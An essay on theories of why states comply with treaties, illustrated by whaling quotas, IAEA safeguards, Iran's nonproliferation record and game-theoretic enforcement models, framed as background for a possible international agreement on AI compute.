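# Why states comply with international regimes: management, enforcement and legitimacy, tested on nuclear nonproliferation and applied to AI compute

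## What compliance means and what the nonproliferation regime requires

States seem to keep most treaties most of the time, although no higher authority can force them to, and political scientists and international lawyers both study why. A person who breaks a domestic law may face police and a court, but a state that breaks a treaty faces only other states, which may not think a response worth the trouble. Simmons (2010), in *Treaty Compliance and Violation*, put the number of treaties in effect at about 3,000 among groups of states and 27,000 between pairs of them.

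The best-known statement of this impression is by the American legal scholar Louis Henkin, who wrote that "almost all nations observe almost all principles of international law" and nearly all their obligations. Lawyers have repeated the sentence ever since, "without anyone, so far as we know, supplying any empirical evidence", as Chayes and Chayes (1993) remarked in *On Compliance*. They doubted that anyone could supply it. Iraq, for example, respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia but invaded Iran and Kuwait, and there is no obvious way to weigh the three borders against the two invasions. They thought the opposite claim, that states break their word whenever doing so serves their interests, was just as hard to test, because an analyst can nearly always find some interest that a state served by complying. They adopted a general tendency to comply as a working assumption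 because they thought it useful to people who draft and run treaties.

If we cannot determine the overall rate of compliance, we should ask instead whether a particular rule changed what a particular state did and, if so, how. Answering that requires using terms carefully.

### Compliance and effectiveness

Compliance is behaviour that matches what a rule requires, whatever the reason for it. A country with no whaling ships, for example, complies with every whaling quota. Even a treaty with full compliance can be wholly ineffective, because effectiveness is how far a treaty changes behaviour or reduces the problem it addresses, compared with a world without it.

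Chayes and Chayes used whaling as their example. They wrote that the members of the 1946 whaling convention complied fully with the quotas set by the International Whaling Commission, but the whale population still crashed because the quotas were too high. The distinction between compliance and effectiveness is sound, but the claim of full compliance has since turned out to be false. In *Too Much Is Never Enough*, Ivashchenko and Clapham used declassified Soviet industry reports and interviews with former whalers to reconstruct three decades of secret illegal whaling by the Soviet Union, a party to the convention. They estimate that Soviet fleets killed about 534,000 whales and hid some 178,700 of them from the Commission. In the Antarctic, the fleets reported 2,710 humpbacks and killed 48,721. The deception came out only after the Cold War, so Chayes and Chayes were working from the record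 as most people then knew it.

The legal limits were too high, as objective observers could see within the Commission's first decade, so full compliance would not have saved the stocks. The record was clean partly because nobody checked it. Whaling had no independent inspection before 1972, according to *What's the catch?*, a study of Japanese sperm whale catches, and until then the Commission could not verify the numbers its members sent in. False numbers also led to worse rules. Soviet fleets in the North Pacific killed large numbers of undersized female sperm whales and reported them as males. The Commission, believing that whalers were taking too many males, lowered the minimum legal length to shift hunting towards the smaller females, even though the females were the depleted ones.

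### Four acts that are easy to confuse

A state can join a treaty, comply with it, accept new duties under it, or leave it. Evidence about one of these acts is weak evidence about the others, and Iran's dealings with the nuclear nonproliferation regime show how much a state's behavior can differ across them.

Iran has belonged to the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (the NPT) since 1970, as a state that promised never to acquire the weapons. Its compliance record is bad. In June 2025 the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, found it in breach of its inspection agreement. In 2003 Iran had signed a further agreement that added stricter inspection duties, but it never ratified that agreement, applied it for two periods and stopped in 2021. Iran has not left the treaty, although in November 2026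 the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that appoints its Supreme Leader, asked the authorities to study withdrawal. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran* (2026) reported that Iran was still a member. Earlier that month its foreign minister had said that Iran upholds its commitments under the treaty.

These acts also differ in legal standing. A state that declines an optional agreement doesn't breach any obligation by doing so. Withdrawing from the NPT is not in itself a breach either, because the treaty has an exit clause, although a state may use that clause to escape the consequences of earlier cheating. A researcher who counts refusals or withdrawals as breaches will get the wrong answer about why states comply.

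### Selection effects

Comparing members with non-members brings a different risk, a selection effect. This is a misleading correlation that arises because people, or states, choose which group they belong to. Suppose an office invites its staff to sign a pledge to drink no alcohol in January. Most of those who sign already drink little, and the heavy drinkers do not sign. The organiser sees that the signers drank far less that month and credits the pledge, although they would have drunk less than their colleagues anyway.

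States also choose which treaties bind them, since a treaty binds only the states that ratify it. Simmons points out that ratification is not random. Where it is politically difficult, the governments willing to ratify tend to be those that already meant to comply. Membership then predicts compliance without explaining it. Statistical methods can correct for some of this selection, but Simmons calls them highly imperfect.

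Sceptics make this charge against the NPT. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, sets out their view that the treaty mostly screens states, because those that sign already have little desire for a bomb and would have shown the same restraint without signing.

Selection also distorts the evidence on punishment, but in the opposite direction, making punishment look less effective than it is. States choose which rules to risk breaking, as well as which treaties to join, so the cases that come to light are a skewed sample. A government that fears sanctions may never start a weapons programme, and no dataset will record the threat as a success. The governments that do go ahead have usually judged that they can withstand sanctions, so the sanctions that follow look ineffective.

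### The nonproliferation regime, step by step

The NPT came into force in 1970 and had 191 member states at its 2026 review conference, according to Việt Nam News' *11th NPT Review Conference under Việt Nam's presidency concludes* (2026). The treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five members that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, Russia (as heir to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. They may not transfer nuclear weapons to others or help others make them. Every other member promises not to acquire them. In return, the treaty recognises a right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits all members, including the five, to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, though it sets no deadline. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons. A member may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides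 that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. Only North Korea has withdrawn, in 2003, and it carried out its first nuclear test in 2006.

*Safeguards* are the accounting and inspections the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Each treaty member without nuclear weapons must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the agency. The state declares its nuclear material and where it is held, and keeps accounts of what comes in and goes out. Inspectors compare the accounts with what they find on site, take measurements, and install seals and cameras. Their benchmark is the "significant quantity", the amount from which a state could make a weapon, which the agency sets at 25 kilograms for weapons-grade uranium. The five nuclear-weapon states have no equivalent duty under the treaty, though all five have voluntarily opened some civilian sites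 to inspection.

This system had a gap much like the one in the whaling regime, because inspectors mostly checked what a state had declared. In 1991, after the Gulf War, it emerged that Iraq, an NPT member under safeguards, had been running a large secret weapons programme. According to CSIS, the IAEA's board then affirmed that the agency must verify that declarations are complete as well as correct, with no hidden material or sites. Completeness is much harder to verify, because inspectors have to look for things that nobody has listed.

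The Additional Protocol, which the board approved in 1997, helps inspectors detect undeclared nuclear activity. A state that accepts it reports on a wider range of activity, from uranium mining to the manufacture of enrichment equipment, and lets inspectors visit more places at short notice and take environmental samples. More than 130 states have concluded one. But it is optional, and inspectors can still miss undeclared work in states that refuse it. In Syria, for example, the agency largely missed a reactor being built at Al-Kibar, which Israel bombed in 2007.

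When inspectors do find something wrong, the IAEA's statute lays down a route:

1. The inspectors report to the Director General, who heads the agency's staff and passes the report to the Board of Governors.
2. The Board, which consists of 35 member governments, votes on whether the facts amount to a breach. This vote is the noncompliance finding. Inspectors supply the evidence, but governments make the decision.
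3. The Board calls on the state to put things right, and reports the breach to all IAEA members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. It may also cut off technical help.
4. The Security Council may make demands, impose sanctions, authorise force, or do nothing. Its five permanent members can each veto action, and they are the same five states that the NPT allows to keep nuclear weapons.

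The statute sets no deadline for the Board to report a finding to the Security Council. The Board found against Iran on 12 June 2025 but did not pass a resolution reporting Iran to the Council until the following year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*.

The Iranian case also shows that the Board can find a state in noncompliance without proof that it is building a bomb. The Board based its finding on Iran's repeated failures since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material and activities at several undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the day after the vote, the United States joined in on 22 June, and the agency withdrew its inspectors. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation, and the Director General replied that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. According to the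 text of his report in *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت*, an exclusive from the Iranian news site Tabnak, by November 2026 the agency could no longer confirm where Iran's enriched uranium was or rule out diversion. This loss of knowledge is serious in itself, but it is not evidence of a weapon.

The bombing went through none of the four steps. The NPT has no enforcement mechanism of its own, as CSIS notes, and leaves punishment to individual states and coalitions. Safeguards can help them detect violations.

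Supplier export controls restrict what a would-be cheat can buy. The NPT forbids its members to supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to any state without nuclear weapons unless safeguards cover the material. In 1974 India, which had not joined the treaty, tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, now some four dozen governments. They agree on common lists of sensitive goods and on conditions of sale, and since 1992 they have generally required a buyer to place all its nuclear activity under safeguards. The group is not a treaty body and has no inspectors. Each government applies the guidelines through its own export licences, so how strict the controls are depends on the national officials who run them.

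### Why this regime is a good test

A government that believes it needs nuclear weapons to survive has about as strong a motive to cheat on a treaty as any government is likely to have. If advice and technical help are enough to keep states compliant with the nonproliferation rule, they should be enough for almost any other rule. The rule is also openly unequal, which makes it a hard case for any claim that states comply because they think a rule is fair. *Iran considers leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (Khatiri, 2026) reports that the Paydari Front, a hardline Iranian faction, cited the treaty's two tiers when it called for withdrawal in October 2026.

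In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there could be 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s; there are nine today. Over more than half a century, the NPT has had faithful members, reluctant ones and several that cheated, including Iraq, Libya, Syria, North Korea and Iran. That is a small number of breaches to generalise from, and there is no world without the NPT to compare with ours. CSIS doubts that anyone will ever establish the treaty's causal effect with certainty, but judges that the treaty has probably helped.

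Some of the people now interested in this record want to regulate artificial intelligence. A *compute agreement* would be an international agreement, made for safety reasons, to report, inspect or limit large concentrations of AI chips and the training runs that use them. AI chips are the specialised processors that developers use to build and run their most capable models, and a training run is the long computation, spread over thousands of these chips, that produces a model. No such agreement is in force, so anyone asking whether states would comply with one has to argue from other regimes and from theory.

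Three theories address why states comply with international regimes. On the managerial view, breaches occur mostly because rules are ambiguous, states lack the capacity to comply or circumstances have changed, and the best response is help, transparency and persuasion. On the enforcement view, states comply with demanding rules only when the expected penalty for cheating outweighs the gain. On the legitimacy view, states comply partly because they believe they ought to obey a rule or the institution behind it.

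## The managerial view: most breaches are problems to be solved

The managerial view comes mainly from two American lawyers, Abram Chayes, who was the State Department's chief legal adviser under President Kennedy, and Antonia Handler Chayes, who was a senior Air Force official under President Carter. They set it out in their 1993 article and developed it in a book, *The New Sovereignty* (1995). They thought that scholars who assume states only calculate their interests end up recommending military or economic sanctions and overlook the routine work that keeps most treaties going.

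### Why states might tend to comply

The Chayeses gave three reasons for finding their working assumption plausible, but they did not claim that these reasons would produce compliance in any particular case.

One reason is that decisions take time and staff. A government can't reassess every treaty every month, so it keeps following the rules it has adopted unless something important changes. Ministries write the treaty into their procedures. Officials who dislike it usually argue about what it means, because it is hard to persuade others to break it outright.

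Another reason to expect compliance is that states have an interest in the treaties they sign. No state has to sign a treaty, and the text usually reflects years of bargaining inside governments as well as between them. The American position for the 1985 ozone convention, for example, needed clearance from the Departments of Commerce and Energy, the Environmental Protection Agency, NASA and several other bodies. Some of the officials who negotiate a treaty will later have to run it, so they have a reason to write rules their own government can follow. The Chayeses argued that if breaches are endemic, the original bargain probably didn't suit the states bound by it.

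They acknowledged a gap in this argument. A government's incentives when it signs may differ from its incentives when it has to perform, especially if it gave up more than it gained. Long negotiation doesn't guarantee that states will accept the result either. The United States sponsored the UN conference on the law of the sea, which lasted more than ten years, and then rejected the result.

The last reason is that states, like people, generally accept that they ought to obey the law. The Chayeses illustrated this with the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against each other's missiles. Without the treaty, a new Soviet missile defence would have led the United States to build its own or take some other military step. With the treaty in force, building the same system would have broken a promise, which the Chayeses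 expected to damage all relations between the two countries. But an enforcement theorist could accept all of this and call the hostile reaction a penalty. The Chayeses' other main evidence, the care that governments take over drafting, is also ambiguous, because a government that expects the other side to cheat will draft carefully too.

### Where breaches come from

If states mostly intend to comply, most breaches need some explanation other than a decision to cheat. The Chayeses thought wilful violation was infrequent, but their evidence was thin. They appealed to "a passing familiarity with foreign affairs" and to a survey by the political scientist Robert Keohane. In two hundred years of American foreign relations, Keohane found only forty theoretically interesting cases in which there was a serious question of whether to honour an inconvenient commitment. The survey covers only one country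 and the commitments it chose to make. The Chayeses also conceded that some governments had joined human rights treaties with no serious intention of keeping them.

They attributed most other breaches to ambiguity, limited capacity and the passage of time. As lawyers, they thought of these as defences. If a state acts in good faith and the other parties accept its excuse, it has not, strictly speaking, violated the treaty.

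**Ambiguity.** The ABM Treaty required new early-warning radars to stand "along the periphery" of a country's territory and face outward. The Soviet Union put some radars as far as 400 kilometres from the border, and it was debatable whether they were on the periphery. The United States did not react, and some observers thought this encouraged the Soviet decision to build another near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. More detailed drafting can reduce such ambiguity, but it also creates loopholes, because anything missing from a long list of forbidden acts may seem to be allowed.

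**Limited capacity.** Any government can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30 percent it has to change how power companies and drivers behave. That is much harder, and takes legislation, inspectors, technical knowledge and money. Four years after governments signed the 1987 Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, only about half its members had fully complied with the requirement to report their annual consumption of those chemicals. An expert group found that most of the members that had not reported were developing countries, which for the most part could not report without technical help.

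Rich states have capacity problems too. Inspectors in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War found that its secret nuclear programme had bought from suppliers in the United States and West Germany, among others. The Chayeses presumed that those countries had the greatest will and ability to control such exports.

Large social and economic changes take years, so a treaty judged too early may look worse than it is. The ozone convention of 1985 required little more than cooperation in research. Two years later the Montreal Protocol required members to halve their consumption of the main ozone-depleting chemicals by 2000, and in 1990 they agreed to phase them out by that date. Circumstances can also change after a treaty is signed. The Soviet Union probably had the means to destroy the nuclear weapons covered by the START agreement, but it then broke up, and many of its successor states may have lacked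 the money and expertise to do so.

### How much compliance is enough

Many American drivers go about ten miles an hour over the limit on interstate highways, and the police mostly leave them alone. The Chayeses thought treaties worked in a similar way, with a regime needing an "acceptable" level of compliance, enough to protect the interests the treaty was designed to safeguard. The members settle that level through politics rather than by formula, and it varies with the treaty, the kind of breach and who commits it.

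So one breach need not bring a treaty down. Members will often go on complying while others cheat, because they still benefit from the treaty on balance. But there may be a tipping point. In 1989 the parties to the convention on trade in endangered species banned commercial trade in ivory, but the treaty allowed any member to opt out. If Japan, a major importer, had opted out, little would have remained of the ban. The United States and several European countries pressed Japan to accept the ban, and it did.

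Security treaties should in principle require stricter compliance, because a state may suffer serious harm if it relies on a partner that cheats. Yet the Chayeses found some tolerance of violations here as well. American presidents sent Congress long lists of alleged Soviet violations without making any serious move to leave the treaties. Even the Krasnoyarsk radar, widely seen as a deliberate breach, did not end the ABM Treaty. American leaders judged that it left the basic bargain intact, since neither side was deploying a nationwide missile defence.

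The Chayeses described the NPT as a stricter case. In the 1970s American pressure ended South Korean and Taiwanese plans to build reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from spent reactor fuel. In the early 1990s, under heavier pressure, North Korea signed a safeguards agreement and let inspectors in. After the Gulf War the UN Security Council imposed inspection and disarmament on Iraq. The Chayeses concluded that compliance among members remained high and that the regime had survived the breaches. They wrote in 1993, before North Korea left the treaty and tested a weapon.

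These examples fit the idea of an acceptable level, but they fit the managerial remedies poorly, because outsiders applied pressure or coercion in each case. The comparison with speeding is also weaker for nuclear weapons. A highway still works when thousands of drivers go slightly too fast, but a single member that secretly builds a bomb may lead its neighbours to reconsider their own promises.

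### What treaty managers should do

The managerial remedies form a sequence that begins with reporting, in which members say what they have done and what they hold. A missing report may show only that a ministry is short of staff, and the Chayeses thought members could usually forgive it. But when a regime depends on the numbers, as the Montreal Protocol does, its staff and members should work to obtain them.

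Verification comes next, because members need a way to check each other's reports. It works best when the treaty regulates something that inspectors can easily see. From 1954, marine pollution treaties limited how much oil a tanker could discharge on a voyage, but nobody could readily measure discharges at sea, and stricter limits brought only modest results. In 1978 governments required all new tankers to have separate ballast tanks, which keep oil out of the water that ships take on for stability. The tanks were expensive, but shipping authorities could easily check for them, and compliance was close to 100 percent. Verification also has drawbacks for the states that demand it. When the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to almost unlimited on-site inspection, the United States backed away from its earlier insistence on it.

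Once a problem comes to light, the response depends on its cause. If members disagree about what a rule means, they need a way to settle the dispute. Few states accept a court's compulsory authority, but a treaty can authorize one of its own bodies to interpret the rules. The International Monetary Fund's governing board used such a power to decide that the Fund could attach economic conditions to its loans. If a state lacks the means to comply, it needs money or technical help. The Montreal Protocol was the first treaty whose members promised developing countries significant help with the extra costs of compliance.

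Throughout this process the other members ask the state to justify its conduct. The Chayeses called this "jawboning". The state offers an explanation and other governments examine it, in public and in private. If the rule was unclear, they clarify it, and if the state needed help, they provide it. Once they have dealt with each excuse, the state has to either obey the rule or openly defy it. The Chayeses thought that even powerful states found this very uncomfortable.

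Krasnoyarsk was their main example. The Soviet Union maintained for years that the radar tracked objects in space and so fell outside the ban, but it eventually admitted the breach and agreed to eliminate the radar. The United States had tied progress on future arms control agreements to a solution, however, so the Soviet Union was not responding to persuasion alone. Their other example, Iraq's repeated retreats in confrontations with inspectors after 1991, is even weaker evidence for persuasion, because Iraq had just lost a war and the Security Council had made inspection part of the ceasefire terms.

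### Why they distrusted sanctions

The Chayeses objected to making sanctions the usual response to noncompliance, though they did not rule them out for flagrant cases. Sanctions harm the countries that impose them as well as the target, which makes it hard to assemble a willing coalition. In *The New Sovereignty* they argued that treaties rarely grant the power to impose sanctions, that members rarely use this power when they have it, and that sanctions are unlikely to work when imposed.

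They also doubted that sanctions were legitimate. An effective sanctions campaign generally needs a great power to lead it, so weaker states face penalties that powerful states can escape. A state that acts alone may also undermine the rules it claims to defend. When the United States used its own trade law to punish breaches of world trade rules, critics said the penalties themselves broke those rules, which required members to settle disputes together.

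But the Chayeses' own cases include threats that seem to have worked. The International Whaling Commission urged Japan for a considerable time to join a temporary halt to whaling, and Japan agreed only when the United States threatened trade sanctions. In the ivory dispute, the United States hinted at trade sanctions, and other members threatened not to hold their next conference in Kyoto. These cases suggest that jawboning may depend on the possibility of something worse, and if it does, we can't judge how much sanctions matter by how rarely states use them. The cases don't show, however, that sanctions usually succeed.

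### A test on European air pollution

Much of the Chayeses' evidence consists of examples they chose. A 2018 study tested all three of their explanations on a single treaty, the 1999 Gothenburg Protocol. The protocol gave its European members national ceilings for four air pollutants, to be met by 2010. Because the ceilings are in tonnes, anyone can measure whether a state met its target and, if not, by how much it missed.

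The study tested for ambiguity and found that the wording was clear and that no member had disagreed about it. To test for capacity, it used statistical models, which showed that richer states and those with more effective governments did not comply more. Members had also had enough time to prepare, and unexpected developments explained only a small part of the failures. All members met their sulphur targets, but Germany, which did not lack administrative resources, exceeded its 2010 ceiling for nitrogen oxides by about 23 percent.

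Later work extended the capacity test to 176 national targets under five European air pollution protocols. Greater capacity went with worse compliance, even after allowing for the size of the cut each target required. Norway's record suggests a possible reason. Experts warned the government early that it would miss its nitrogen oxide target, and it knew of affordable ways to cut emissions, but for years it gave priority to its oil industry, which its capable officials helped to grow. Norway introduced a tax on nitrogen oxides in 2007, too late to meet the deadline. The tax is a problem for the enforcement view too, because Norway accepted real costs without any international penalty.

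The Gothenburg result seriously challenges the managerial view, but it comes from a single treaty. Its precise numerical ceilings leave little room for ambiguity. Most European governments also have middling or high capacity by world standards, so the test provides little evidence about states like those that failed to report under the Montreal Protocol.

Success rates alone are a poor basis for choosing between the theories. *Screening or constraining?*, a 2023 study of European air pollution treaties, points out that managerial and enforcement scholars both expect members to meet their targets more often than non-members. Managerial scholars credit the treaty's constraints, while enforcement scholars argue that the states that join were already more likely to meet the targets. Enforcement scholars add that many treaties have good records because they require little.

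### What the view predicts for nuclear breaches

A fair test on nuclear breaches therefore has to cover how they began and how they ended. If the managerial view holds, most breaches should involve a real dispute about what safeguards require, a regulator without the staff or equipment to keep proper accounts, or a change that the state has not had time to make. States with weak nuclear administrations should commit more breaches, and technical help should reduce the number. The view would be less plausible if most of the governments involved understood the rule, had the means to obey it and hid what they were doing.

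The managerial process is supposed to resolve innocent failures early, so a high share of the cases that reach a formal noncompliance finding should be wilful, even if most breaches are innocent. A list of deliberate cheats from the IAEA Board's records would show that the remaining cases are those least suited to clarification and technical help, but it would not refute the claim that most lapses are innocent.

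For those serious cases, the managerial view predicts only that inspection, publicity and repeated demands for an explanation will usually get a state to correct the breach without a credible threat of sanctions or force. If states usually gave way only under such a threat, or continued the breach after every excuse had failed, these remedies would not be enough.

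## The enforcement view: demanding agreements need matching penalties

The managerial case starts from the observation that states mostly keep their treaties even though other states rarely punish violations. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted this but argued that compliance is high because most treaties ask for little, so a state would gain little by cheating even if nobody punished it. They saw nothing wrong with such treaties. But a good record on easy promises is weak evidence that states will keep hard ones, such as steep cuts in arms or pollution.

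### Easy pieces and hard ones

They illustrated the point with a story about school orchestras. A school board member doubts that spending on music does any good. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75 percent less, and fifteen in a rival district that has made no cuts. She hears few mistakes in either district and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But an orchestra that rehearses less can avoid embarrassing itself by playing easier music, such as Haydn instead of Mahler or Stravinsky. She can learn little about the value of rehearsals from the number of mistakes unless she also accounts for the difficulty of the music.

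Governments choose which treaties to make, and they seldom spend years negotiating rules that they expect members to keep breaking. A high compliance rate could therefore mean that states will keep almost any promise without enforcement, or that they only make promises that need little enforcement.

To tell these apart, researchers need a measure of difficulty. Downs and colleagues used *depth of cooperation*, which is how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. If a country would have cut its emissions by 25 percent anyway, a treaty that demands a 30 percent cut is shallow. Nobody can observe what the country would have done, so Downs and colleagues suggested estimating it from conditions at the time of signing or from the earlier trend, and called both estimates crude. If emissions were already falling, comparing the treaty's target with emissions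 in the year of signing will make the treaty look deeper than it is.

A treaty can also be deeper for some members than for others. Downs wrote in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (1998) that the NPT's founders went ahead without India, China and others that would not accept its "very modest constraints", but those constraints are modest only for a government that does not want a bomb.

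Deep agreements need enforcement only where states have a reason to cheat. States have hardly any reason to break common rules for international bank transfers or emergencies at sea, because a state that ignores them mostly makes trouble for itself. Arms limits and tariff cuts, by contrast, can create a *prisoners' dilemma*, in which both sides do better if both comply than if both cheat, but each does best by cheating while the other complies. Downs and colleagues admitted that their argument "fizzles" if such situations are rare in the areas that matter.

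### The tariff model

Their model has two countries that tax each other's goods. Without an agreement, each charges a tariff of 100 percent. Both would be better off if both charged less, but each government is tempted to protect its own industries while the other country's market stays open. The game runs as follows:

1. The two governments agree to cut their tariffs by the same percentage.
2. In every period, each government either keeps to the agreed tariff or raises its own.
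3. If one of them raises its tariff, even slightly, the other suspends the agreement, and both go back to 100 percent for a set number of periods.
4. Each government values the future slightly less than the present. The *discount factor* is 0.95, so a benefit that arrives one period from now is worth 95 percent of the same benefit today.

The agreement holds if each government expects to lose at least as much during the suspension as it would gain by cheating. Deeper cuts make this condition harder to meet, because the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. In their formula for each country's payoff, doubling the cut quadruples the one-period gain from cheating.

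A 5 percent tariff cut needs only a two-period suspension as punishment. Longer suspensions can support deeper cuts, but with diminishing returns, and even a permanent suspension supports a cut of at most 37.19 percent. Beyond that point the temptation to cheat is too great, because a suspension can at worst put a country back where it would have been without the treaty, and the distant part of that loss counts for little today. These figures depend on the payoffs chosen for the example, so they aren't estimates for any real trade agreement. The general result is that deeper treaties need larger penalties, and that the threat of suspension alone can't sustain some treaties that would benefit everyone.

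The penalty needed to deter a breach depends on what the cheat gains, not on how much the victim loses. Suppose a state gains 10 from a breach and its partner loses 2. A penalty of 2 would compensate the partner but leave the cheat 8 ahead. Downs and colleagues concluded that fairness and justice "must take a back seat to the correct disincentive."

### A simplified condition for deterrence

The following condition simplifies the model and leaves out the details of tariffs. Complying pays when

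G ≤ p × L × (δ + δ² + … + δ^k)

Here G is what a state gains by cheating for one period, p is the chance that others detect it, L is what it loses in each period of punishment, δ is the discount factor, and k is the number of punishment periods. The terms in brackets add up the punishment periods and give less weight to later ones.

If δ is 0.95, detection is certain (p = 1) and each period of punishment causes a loss of 1 (L = 1), then two periods of punishment deter any gain up to 0.95 + 0.9025, or about 1.85. Endless punishment deters any gain up to 19. The table gives the shortest punishment that would deter gains of different sizes, with certain detection and with a 50% chance of detection.

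| Gain from cheating (G) | Periods needed if detection is certain | Periods needed if the chance is one in two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 6 | 15 |
| 9 | 13 | 58 |
| 10 | 15 | No length is enough |
| 20 | No length is enough | No length is enough |

Better inspection can therefore partly substitute for harsher punishment. Dai (2002), in *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes*, argues that violations must be detected before they can be punished, and points out that regimes differ greatly in how they detect them. The NPT has international inspectors, while most human rights bodies rarely do more than collect governments' reports on themselves.

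But detection deters nobody if L is zero. The Chayeses thought that a high chance of discovery would discourage deliberate cheating regardless of the prospect of sanctions, because it reduces the expected benefit. Discovery can reduce that benefit if the other members respond in time to spoil the gain. If they only note the breach, the cheat keeps what it gained.

The condition also assumes that other states learn of a breach within one period, which may be too optimistic for a secret programme, and that they never accuse an innocent state. Downs considered false alarms, which can set off a series of retaliations that neither side wanted if states answer every apparent breach in kind. He thought it better to demand more evidence before punishing and to make the penalty larger. Politicians may find that difficult, because their opponents can accuse them of ignoring violations while they wait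 for proof.

### Do deeper treaties carry stronger penalties?

Researchers cannot directly observe how much a government would gain by cheating, so Downs and colleagues examined the treaties themselves. They reasoned that if enforcement hardly matters, states should have made many deep agreements without it, but they found few.

The arms agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union in the 1970s were mostly shallow. The first SALT agreement, in 1972, froze land-based missile launchers at roughly the number each side already had or was building. It let both sides add submarine-launched missiles and did little to stop them from improving their weapons. SALT II required real cuts in launchers and bombers, but it allowed a 40 percent increase in missiles with several separately aimed warheads. With the cruise missiles permitted on bombers, total nuclear weapons could rise by 50 to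 70 percent. The arms control scholar Jozef Goldblat observed that the limits were remarkably close to what both governments planned to build anyway.

They judged the Montreal Protocol shallow too, although managerial scholars often cite it as a success. Most of the cuts in ozone-depleting emissions came before ratification, and the economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler concluded that the protocol codified reductions polluters were already willing to make. Downs added that large American producers had reason to lobby for the treaty because they had developed substitutes. This evidence is less convincing than the evidence on SALT. Companies may have invested in substitutes partly because they expected regulation, and the early cuts are a poor guide to how demanding the later phase-out was.

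Trade offers a better test, because its rules became stricter over time. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main postwar trade treaty, a government that lost a dispute could veto the ruling, and members used the treaty's formal sanctions only once. The negotiations that created the World Trade Organization (WTO) lowered many more trade barriers and removed the veto. A ruling now stood unless every member rejected it, and if the losing government neither changed its policy nor offered compensation, the winner automatically received permission to retaliate. Downs and colleagues argued that governments would not have accepted the deeper commitments without these changes. They saw the same pattern in Europe, where member states gave the European Court of Justice more power to punish breaches as they agreed to closer integration.

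Downs and two colleagues later looked for the pattern in a larger sample, the fifty environmental agreements on a UN register that were in force and that the United States had signed. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or mentioned only non-binding arbitration, five were too vague to classify, and ten referred explicitly to sanctions, fines or enforcement through domestic law. The researchers scored each agreement for depth and for strength of enforcement. Downs reported a correlation of 0.74 between the two scores, which is strong on a scale where 0 means no correlation and 1 a perfect one.

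The result is still a correlation between two rough scores. The researchers measured depth by how much behaviour had changed since each agreement was signed. This credits a treaty with changes that would have happened anyway, which was their own complaint about praise for the Montreal Protocol. The result also concerns what states choose to write into treaties, and Downs acknowledged that states could be wrong to think that penalties help. The cleanest test would compare deep agreements that differ only in whether they have penalties, but states make too few deep agreements without penalties to allow this. Downs described the data as a small first step and recommended a "healthy dose of skepticism".

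Some critics think that penalties do harm by driving states away. They argue that a treaty should start with soft commitments and nearly universal membership, and that discussion among the members will gradually lead them to want more. Downs compared fourteen environmental agreements built this way with seven that began with a smaller group and stronger enforcement, then admitted others. The typical agreement that started small was 53 percent deeper on his scale, and nearly a third of the inclusive ones seemed to have achieved nothing. The agreements that started small also expanded their membership by an average of 308 percent.

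The founders of a small, strict agreement are probably the states that care most about the problem, so some of this difference may reflect who joined. Downs also warned against applying the lesson everywhere. A security agreement that leaves out the most difficult states may accomplish almost nothing.

### Why states broke the demanding treaties

If states avoid deep treaties, a count of treaties will understate how often the temptation to cheat matters, but the few treaties that do tempt states to cheat should account for a disproportionate share of violations. Downs and colleagues therefore asked whether confusion and incapacity could explain some of the best-known violations.

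The Washington Naval Treaty, which came into force in 1923, limited the warships of the main naval powers. The article describes it as the most ambitious arms control agreement ever written and also the one with the most compliance problems. Japan's cruiser *Atago* and an Italian cruiser were each 20 percent larger than announced. Two American aircraft carriers came to nearly 36,000 tons each, over a limit of 33,000. Some of the treaty's terms were unclear, including "naval base", but a navy that understates the size of its ships is unlikely to be confused about the rule. The article's most dramatic example, the Japanese battleship *Yamato*, did not violate the treaty, because Japan began building it in 1937, after its withdrawal had taken effect.

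Many trade violations were deliberate as well. The United States restricted sugar imports, Japan restricted beef and citrus, and the European Community subsidised its oilseed producers. These governments had capable officials, and few claimed to have misunderstood what their partners expected. They were responding to industries that wanted protection. Downs and colleagues suggested that governments had also kept GATT's penalties weak because of this pressure, since leaders wanted penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough that they could still cheat when an important industry demanded it.

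Fishing agreements failed in a similar way. Eleven international commissions set rules, but many states ignored them, including rich states that could have monitored their own fleets. No government wanted to restrain its fishermen while those from other countries kept fishing. Compliance became easier to enforce once coastal states gained control of waters within 200 miles of their shores.

The tanker rules, which the Chayeses used to show the value of easy verification, also involved penalties. Ports could turn away or detain a tanker that lacked the right certificate. According to the political scientist Ronald Mitchell, whose research both camps rely on, a day's detention cost the operator about $20,000, far more than a typical fine. The case supports both views, and it can't show how much of the effect came from inspection and how much from detention.

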